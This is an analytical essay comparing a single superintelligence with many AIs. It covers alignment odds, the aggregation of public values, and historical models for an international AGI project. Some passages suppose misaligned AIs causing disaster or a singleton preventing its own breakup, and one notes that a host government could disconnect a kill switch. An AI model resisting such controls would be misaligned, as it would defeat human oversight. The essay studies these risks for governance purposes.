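Naam puts the burden of proof on supporters of a singleton. He says the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. But an unprecedented disaster has no historical record, so demanding extremely strong evidence could delay action until it was too late. A better argument for Naam's position is that many AIs could still be brought under one authority later, whereas a singleton could prevent anyone from breaking it up. This favours starting with many, unless a disaster is likely before the world could bring them under one authority.

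In his November 2026 interview, Naam argues that broad access helps people secure their own systems. He expects attacks on software to get worse at first, because attackers adapt faster, but thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run. He also says that people can benefit from plurality even if developers don't publish their models. Competition between several companies with closed models already carries much less risk than one laboratory's monopoly, and open-weight models reduce the danger of monopoly further.

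A reader of *Two AI Futures to Choose From* objects that diversity isn't automatically good, and asks Naam to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The objection is serious wherever defence cannot keep up with attack. A family that owned one of Bostrom's imaginary bombs could destroy a city with it but could not use it to protect themselves from their neighbours.

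Naam would change his mind if an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Taken literally, this narrow condition excludes a model that helps a terrorist create a plague, and one that could kill a billion people without threatening the whole species. Naam responds to concerns about misuse by arguing that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed remedies could themselves lead to totalitarianism. This argument is stronger if the damage is limited and society can recover than if one attack could cause devastation on the scale Bostrom describes.

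### How many aligned AIs would be enough?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare one superintelligence with many by supposing that each has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of living under an aligned AI. If a large number coexist, about a tenth of them would be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be more likely to survive alongside many AIs, because the aligned ones would defend human interests and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

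The two cases look more alike if we count resources instead of survival. A guaranteed tenth of the world's resources is worth the same on average as a 10% chance of having them all. But a tenth of a much larger economy would probably let everyone live well, and most people would prefer that to a gamble they would lose nine times out of ten.

The AIs might also fight, and people could be killed in the fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a high enough risk of lasting conflict would make a single AI safer. Suppose people would survive among many AIs if there were no catastrophic war, but would survive under a single AI only if it was aligned. If the chance of alignment were 10%, many AIs would be safer as long as the chance of such a war was below 90%. If the chance of alignment were 90%, the chance of war would have to be below 10%. Their argument for many AIs is therefore strongest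 when alignment is unlikely, provided a small aligned minority can protect people.

If there are only ten AIs, all of them may be misaligned. If each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If they are so similar that either all or none are aligned, that probability is only 10%.

Reversing the assumptions reverses the answer. Suppose each AI has a 90% chance of being safe, but one bad AI is enough to cause a disaster. Ten independent AIs are then all safe with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%, while a single AI is safe 90% of the time. In this table, the ten partly correlated AIs have a 50% chance of all sharing the same fate and are otherwise independent:

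| Probability of a good outcome | One AI | Ten independent AIs | Ten partly correlated AIs | Ten fully correlated AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one aligned AI is enough | 10% | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| Each has a 90% chance of being safe, and one bad AI causes a disaster | 90% | 35% | 62% | 90% |

Correlated failures among AIs leave people worse off if they need only one good AI among several, but better off if they need every AI to be safe. Models from different developers already make many of the same errors on tests, but nobody knows how strongly their alignment failures would be correlated.

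Reality may lie between the two rows, with people needing several good AIs but able to tolerate some bad ones. If the ten AIs are independent, the probability that enough are aligned is:

| Number that must be aligned | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 65% | Almost 100% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 7% | Almost 100% |
| At least 6 of 10 | 0.01% | 99.8% |
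| All 10 | Almost 0% | 35% |

Ten AIs that each had a 10% chance of being aligned would be a worse gamble than one such AI if people needed at least three of the ten to be aligned. If each had a 90% chance and people needed a majority, ten would be much safer than one.

How many AIs need to be safe depends largely on the offence–defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defending. If one of ten AIs could release a plague faster than the other nine could produce a vaccine, all ten would have to be safe. If defence were easy and reliable, one or two aligned AIs might be able to protect everyone. Ten AIs could therefore be safer than one against computer attacks but more dangerous in biology.

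The answer therefore depends on how closely the AIs' failures are correlated, whether attack is easier than defence, and whether a few good systems or a few bad ones are enough to prevail. It also depends on the AIs' relative power, since the one aligned AI among ten might be the weakest.

These calculations assume that a single AI would be no more likely to be aligned than each of the ten. Without a race, its developers could spend more time on safety. If this raised their chance of success from 10% to more than 65%, a single AI would be better even if one aligned AI among ten independent ones were enough to protect people. But success here means alignment with humanity's values, so an AI that faithfully served a dictator would count as a failure, and the developers would have to know what those values are.

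## Could everyone accept the same AI as beneficial?

Eight billion people will never agree with everything one AI does. Suppose it follows 100 principles and 95% of people agree with each. If their disagreements are independent, only about 0.6% of people (0.95^100) agree with all 100. The real share would be higher, because someone who rejects one principle often rejects several related ones, but it would still be far from everyone.

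People can accept something without fully agreeing with it. Most people whose party loses an election still pay their taxes and obey the new government's laws, because they think the election was fair, know the government's power has limits, and can vote it out next time. They might accept an AI for similar reasons, even if they think some of its principles are wrong. But someone who uses an AI only because every employer demands it has not accepted it in this sense.

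### What people would want if they knew more

One way to look for shared values is to ask what people would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but not his wishes. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should always make this distinction. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed.

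A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so the AI would not simply follow the majority. It would need much less agreement to prevent something than to impose it. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, which could be replaced with something better if that was what humanity was predicted to want.

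Part of the proposal's purpose is to give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who fear making a terrible mistake and ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building a superintelligence. He would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, but he might agree to be guided by what all humanity would want if it were wiser. By the same reasoning, the programmers should follow that advice themselves. The argument works only on builders who doubt their own wisdom, and people who want to rule the world may have no such doubts.

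It is also doubtful that people's wishes would converge. Two people who disagree about nuclear power might agree if they knew how many deaths each source of energy would cause. But they could know everything about how pigs feel and still disagree about how much a pig's pain matters. Moral philosophers have thought about such questions for longer than most people, and they remain divided. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 31% leaned towards moral theories based on consequences, 32% towards those based on duties and 37% towards those based on virtues of character. This is weak evidence, because philosophers are not the wiser people Yudkowsky has in mind, and those who disagree about theory often agree about particular cases.

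Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20% from all future decisions. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because the programmers would be imposing their own values. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project. This would protect people from some disasters but give one person a veto over humanity's future.

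The proposal does not require living people's consent. Yudkowsky expects even a good future to contain things that would horrify people now, just as modern America would horrify Americans of 1800. Almost everyone might therefore reject an AI that carried out his plan perfectly. Ordinary people also could not easily check a claim about what they would want if they were wiser, so a dictator could use such a claim as an excuse. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought the plan was far too difficult for a first attempt at superintelligence.

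### Principles that people can endorse for different reasons

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that even someone who had discovered the true morality could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building that morality into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who disagree. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moralities could all consider fair.

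People can support the same principle for different reasons, which the political philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus." A Catholic might oppose torture because God made human life sacred, and an atheist because of the suffering it causes. Both could accept an AI that refuses to help torturers without giving up any of their beliefs.

Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising candidate, since people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended them. But the more widely people support a right, the less guidance it tends to give. Most people accept that nobody should torture or kill them, but this gives an AI little help in deciding how to divide a health budget. A right to medical care would help more, but fewer people and governments support it.

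Published AI guidelines have a similar problem. Anna Jobin and colleagues examined 84 of them in 2019 and found growing agreement on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed about what these words meant. For instance, two people who both want a fair AI may disagree about whether it should treat every applicant by the same rules or reduce inequality. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

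Rawls also asks which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects them to want AI to be safe and open to human control, and perhaps to do most for the worst-off. The veil removes the temptation to favour oneself, but the agreement is as hypothetical as the one Yudkowsky describes. Gabriel therefore sees a role for voting and public debate, which can show that people have actually endorsed a principle. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that a global consensus would have little value without deep and inclusive discussion, because people have a right to speak about technology that affects them and nobody knows the whole truth.

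### Adding up preferences

Voting brings problems of its own. Suppose an adult asks an AI how to fast for ten days. Three people rank its possible responses:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Answer fully | Answer with warnings | Refuse |
| Ben | Answer with warnings | Refuse | Answer fully |
| Carla | Refuse | Answer fully | Answer with warnings |

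Carla would rather the AI refused, but if it answers, she doesn't want warnings. Anna and Carla prefer a full answer to one with warnings, Anna and Ben prefer an answer with warnings to a refusal, and Ben and Carla prefer a refusal to a full answer. Whatever the AI does, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result. He considered methods that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer X to Y whenever everyone does, and that the group's order of X and Y depend only on how individuals order those two. Arrow proved that the only methods that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always decide.

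Arrow's theorem shows only that no method meets his conditions for every possible set of rankings. It does not prove that fair collective decisions are impossible, or that every vote ends in a cycle. If Carla's second choice were an answer with warnings, that option would beat each of the others by two votes to one. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the strength of people's preferences, although these methods have to assume that one person's score of 7 means the same as another's.

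Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that the usual way to avoid dictatorship is to relax the condition about other options. Many voting methods then become possible, but they can disagree. In their example, 23 people rank options A, B and C. Four choose the order ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known methods produce three different winners:

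| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | A, by 12 votes to B's 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Compares each pair and drops the narrowest majority in a cycle | B |

Whoever chooses the method could therefore decide what the AI does without changing a single vote.

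AI companies already face this choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a program learns to predict their preferences, and the company trains the model to score well with that program. Conitzer and colleagues point out that some standard versions implicitly use the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Near-copies of an option can distort the result. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins. If a slightly worse copy of Y is added and everyone ranks it just below Y, X gets 120 points and Y gets 140. Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. This matters for chatbots because they often produce nearly identical answers.

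People can also exaggerate their ratings. If two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third honestly gives it 3, the average is 5. The third rater can pull the average down to 4 by giving a 0. If the median (the middle score) were used instead, the result would be 6 either way, so the third rater would gain nothing by exaggerating.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a jury rank each set of answers and that developers combine the rankings using an openly chosen rule. Alternatively, a program could predict how a representative sample of the people affected would rate each answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later research, including proofs that some training methods violate reasonable requirements for combining preferences. Developers can learn from this work what they give up with each rule, but they still have to decide whom to ask and which rule to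 use.

Conitzer and colleagues consider creating separate AIs for groups that disagree, for example by letting each country train a model on its own citizens' feedback. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and create AIs whose goals conflict. This approach also doesn't work for every decision, because a national government may need one system for all its citizens.

### One AI with many viewpoints

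A single AI might avoid such a split by serving different values at once. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could do this. If someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, a model could show:

- **Overton pluralism**, by presenting every reasonable answer (the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable)
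- **steerable pluralism**, by answering from a particular viewpoint on request, such as that of a Jain or a cattle farmer
- **distributional pluralism**, by giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

A student preparing for a debate might want a model that gives all the reasonable answers, a Jain family might want a tutor that shares its values, and a researcher testing a survey might want a model that answers as the public would. The same model can't always do all three, because one that matches a population will sometimes give a single popular answer and leave out other reasonable ones.

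The ordinary training that turns a model into an assistant can make its answers less representative of people's views. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to survey questions with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany. After this training, every model's answers were further from those of all three populations. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between Google's Gemma and Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the distance between Japanese and American respondents was only 0.26. The study covered only a few models, which are now old.

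Newer work suggests that developers can train AI to present a range of views. An earlier system did this by combining a main model with several others, each trained for a particular community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach one small model to present the range by itself, so developers don't always need several models to offer different viewpoints.

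It is hard to tell from a model's results whether it has really adopted a viewpoint. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed different organisations' decision-making processes. In one area, models reached similarly accurate results even though some followed an organisation's process much more closely than others. A hospital might test a model on familiar cases and find that it makes the right decisions, but the model could be using priorities that would lead to a wrong decision in an unusual case.

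One steerable AI could remove much of the need for separate systems where people can decide for themselves. A Muslim and a Hindu can ask the same model for recipes that follow their own dietary rules. Steerability helps much less when people must share a decision. If two countries claim the same island, an AI that agrees with each of them in private does not settle who owns it.

Even in private matters, someone has to decide whose viewpoint counts. A father might set the family's AI to teach his daughter that women should not work, while she asks it to help her apply to university. A government might ask for a version that denies a massacre. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that someone must decide which answers are reasonable and which viewpoints a model may adopt. If everyone shared one AI, its owner could use that power to exclude a view everywhere. With several independent systems,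 a group that disliked one could switch to another.

### Asking the public

Developers have begun to ask the public what those limits should be. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to write an AI's principles with a sample of Americans. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements, such as rules about honesty or harmful content, and cast 38,252 votes on them.

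The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. For example, if 98% of one group agreed but only 40% of the other, the score would be 0.39. If the first group were twice as large as the second, 79% of all participants would agree, but the statement would still fall well below the cut-off of about 0.72.

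Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on tests covering nine social characteristics and did equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and avoiding harm. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. The experiment shows that a company can train a model on public input without making it less useful. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's wishes.

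*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this, because either of the two large groups could block a statement. But a religious minority of 2% would probably be absorbed into one of those groups, and its objections would then barely affect the score.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to questions on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the company's published rules, the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, chance would have produced 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements clustered around politics,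 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its rules, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. All the participants could read English, so the study left out most of humanity. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change its highest-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence on the limits that users cannot override. The company concludes, "There will likely never be a single AI behavior set that suits everyone's needs."

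Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. In later work with the same questions, OpenAI asked people to rate features of a possible answer from −10 (the AI should avoid this) to 10 (the AI should do this). Ratings like these could show when a large group mildly prefers a rule that a small group finds intolerable.

Larger international studies have found both agreement and disagreement. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) collected 40 million decisions from volunteers in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia. A car programmed with the world's average preferences would follow principles that most people share, but give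 them different weight than many people would accept.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The models' ranking depended partly on where the raters came from. In a 2025 study of 15,000 people in five countries, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. People who choose between similar answers may therefore seem to agree more than they do.

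### Governments that refuse foreign AI

A government may reject an AI that suits its people. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, improved its privacy controls and restored the service about four weeks later. In January 2025 the same authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose developer had claimed that European law did not apply to it. Australia and Taiwan then banned DeepSeek from government devices, and South Korea stopped new downloads for about two months.

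China blocks ChatGPT and requires companies to register public chatbots with the state. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to offer their models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere with majority Chinese ownership.

Other governments are paying for models of their own. A state research institute in the United Arab Emirates released its first Falcon model in 2023. In 2025 South Korea chose five teams to develop national models, and India selected the company Sarvam to build one. The same year, two Swiss public universities helped create Apertus, a model whose training data and code are open to inspection.

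These decisions are poor evidence that moral disagreement makes a shared AI impossible. The Italian authority's complaint was about privacy, and it let ChatGPT return after OpenAI made changes, although it continued its investigation. Most of the restrictions on DeepSeek were about data and national security. India's government wants an Indian alternative to ChatGPT, but the country is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, which suggests that many people are happy to use a foreign AI as a tool.

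The refusals are better evidence that governments do not want to depend on a system that foreigners control. A government could approve of every principle in a shared AI and still worry that the owner might change the model, read its citizens' conversations or cut off access during a dispute.

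## Could rival developers be merged into one project?

A government that refuses to depend on a foreign company's AI might accept one that it partly owned. Rival companies might also stop racing if they all belonged to the same project. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) calls the choice between one superintelligent system and many "a real dilemma". Nobody can predict how several systems would interact, so nobody can be confident they would help people. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, which would tempt whoever controlled it.

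Hibbard described his political instincts as somewhat libertarian, but he feared competition between private AIs enough to propose a design that serves everyone's values together. He recognized that it might never be built because companies and nations might not agree on a shared system. Each might then build its own, and those barely able to do so might take less care over ethics.

### From OpenAI's Charter to a "CERN for AI"

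OpenAI's founders had similar worries. In a 2017 email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AI dictatorship. Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Hassabis would create one, but objected that Musk's terms could give Musk the same power.

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026), a blogger who traced changes in the company's wording. In the Charter, reproduced by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

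The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to success. It also suited a race with one clear leader. When several companies are weeks apart, anyone who thinks one will probably succeed within two years is likely to think the same of the others, and each company can claim it will get there first.

Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) points out that the promise is missing from the principles OpenAI published in April 2026. The omission does not amount to a withdrawal, but OpenAI would have had good reason to repeat such a demanding promise if it still meant to keep it. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring.

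OpenAI has never announced that a rival had met the condition. It came closest to a merger in November 2023, when its board discussed combining with Anthropic after dismissing Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever later testified that the talks stopped after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

*Governance of superintelligence*, by OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, had suggested a larger merger in May 2023. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, it said, or developers could agree to limit how much capability grew each year. Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 2026 is closer to the second idea.

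Demis Hassabis said in 2025 interviews that he would like a "CERN for AGI", an international research collaboration named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, alongside a body to monitor dangerous projects. This is probably why Altman called a merger the "Demis plan" when he described his three endings.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed to hand them over to an international monopoly. Experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the first version of the plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone could not stop countries from secretly building bombs, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own all the world's uranium and other bomb materials and to run every mine, refinery and dangerous plant. Countries could still operate peaceful reactors under licence.

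*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. The plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it much tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and no veto over atomic matters. He also left mining and refining to private industry. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months, keep the veto and punish violations under their own laws. In December ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The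 Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Much of the dispute was about who would go first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with, the progress of its research and the size of its uranium supply, and would have to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have disarmed before they could be sure that nobody was building a bomb in secret.

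Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied both sides. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown the Americans where to bomb, so the Soviet Union would have seen them as a threat to its survival.

Many American officials also saw little need to share a technology they expected to monopolise for years. Two science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Stalin had committed himself to building one and probably would not have accepted any international control.

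Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. A deal might have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong, because each could then have given up the same things at the same time. They also say AI would be harder to control than the bomb, partly because private companies develop it and its supply chain is harder to police. There is also no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful, whereas a country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs.

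### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, partly because particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention forbids military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

These rules were easy to accept because knowing the mass of a particle gives no country a military or commercial advantage. If an AI project published everything it learned, it would help outsiders build the same system. CERN never had a monopoly. The United States, which led the field in 1954, stayed outside and built its own accelerators, and West Germany opened a national laboratory while it was a member. CERN shows that countries can share the cost of research for decades, but none of its members had to give up a valuable lead or close its own laboratories.

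### Intelsat

Intelsat is a better precedent for a valuable technology. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries formed it in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend it in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could handle very powerful AI.

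Members invested in Intelsat, earned a return and had free access to its inventions. Their votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But important decisions needed a further 12.5%, which required votes from some European members. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over matters such as budgets or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

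The negotiations took only two years, and by 1969 the satellites covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. MacAskill and Hadshar think it helped to involve few countries and postpone the hardest questions. The allies accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate. The final terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%.

The United States had the technology and money to build a network alone. It chose to share because it wanted prestige in its contest with the Soviet Union, and influence in poorer countries that a commercial network might have neglected. It also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their land.

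Intelsat, however, united the United States with its allies rather than its rivals, and in 1971 the Soviet Union set up a small system of its own. Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted little more than a decade. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of its business, and it became a private company in 2001. It also left military satellites to national armed forces. An AI project could hardly keep military uses separate in this way, because one general-purpose model might be able to both write advertisements and plan air strikes.

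A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading. A spy who stole a trained model would need only enough computers to run it, whereas one who stole Intelsat's blueprints would still have needed a rocket to use them.

### Should the West have only one project?

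Even if the United States and its allies could unite their developers, doing so might be a mistake. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several in terms of racing, the concentration of power and the security of the models.

A merger would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams within one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies without merging them. A merger would also remove the safety benefits of competition.

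The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might increase its lead and give it more time to pause at a dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal Western models or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A single project might also be slower and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, politicians might find it hard to pause even with a large lead.

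The analysis's main concern is the concentration of power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. Fewer outsiders could check its AI for secret loyalties. The project would probably also become more closely tied to the American government, because one president can more easily work closely with one project than with five. Designers could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but the project could later change that policy, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to survive.

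A single project would have fewer separate systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more tempting target. If it employed more people in more buildings than the separate projects combined, spies might even find more ways in.

A merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though Forethought, which holds this view, is very unsure. The view depends partly on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a quarter but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship from 3% to 6%. If the misalignment risk is 8%, the merger would lower it by two percentage points, less than the three points it would add to the risk of dictatorship. If the misalignment risk is 40%, the merger would lower it by ten points, and someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should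 support the merger.

Forethought also rejects the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it, there is room for at least two. The government could also stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell to its rivals models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several. For example, a central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then pass slightly less advanced models to private companies.

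### Proposals for an exclusive international project

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else.

A monopoly could be easier to police, because inspectors would only need to find out whether anyone else was training a very large model. If many developers could train models within agreed limits, inspectors would also have to check what each one was building. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, accept that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, but warn that it could weaken national sovereignty. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Non-proliferation, which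 limits who has a technology and how they use it, is the one multilateral approach with a strong precedent. They think it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible for AI.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed plan and includes a draft treaty. The proposed project, an "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making chips. Members would ban all other frontier training on their territory, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

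The project would divide its shares as follows:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that stop frontier training | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Only countries would vote, in proportion to their shares. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone, but major ones, such as the AI's goals or the release of a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If every share carried a vote, all nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough to pass the two-thirds threshold.

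The plan also includes safeguards against the United States seizing the AI. Half the data centres would be in other countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, and six of them would have to agree to unlock it. Read literally, this rule would let six of the other eight founders unlock a model without the United States, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. The kill switches, on the other hand, might not restrain the country hosting a data centre, because a government that controls the building can try to disconnect the switch.

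As with Intelsat, the first agreement would be temporary. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's smaller members gained from waiting because they expected the American lead to shrink. But if AGI made the United States much stronger, it might have no reason to give up any power in those negotiations.

Forethought tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option, but mainly wants a good plan ready in case a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to consider one. It admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people.

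### What would a merger need?

A merger of rivals would need shared ownership, a way to verify that members had stopped training elsewhere, a bar on outsiders, and a reason for the leader to join. The precedents met these conditions to different degrees:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal plan | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ownership | Through the United Nations | Member states | Member states, led by the United States |
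| Verification | Inspections and licences | Unnecessary | Easy, since satellite launches are hard to hide |
| Bar on outsiders | Complete | None | Partial and temporary |
| Leader's reason to join | Fear of an arms race | The leader stayed out | Prestige and influence |

Only the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have bound the main rivals to give up separate programmes, and it never came into force.

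**Ownership.** A merger would have to reconcile the interests of the AI companies' many owners. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* reports that after OpenAI's restructuring, its non-profit foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is publicly traded. Anthropic is now publicly traded too, and OpenAI is considering a listing.

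A stock-market listing makes a merger easier by giving each company a public price, but it also brings in thousands of investors who paid for a share of that company's success and can vote against a bad deal. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are allowed to weigh a social mission against profit but won't necessarily do so. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company, reports that nine of the 11 members of the OpenAI foundation's board also sit on the board of the business. Those nine would have to decide whether a merger served humanity while also answering to investors who might lose by it.

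Buying shares is also not a substitute for a say in how the AI behaves. A Kenyan pension fund could own a small stake in every leading developer and still have no influence over their models.

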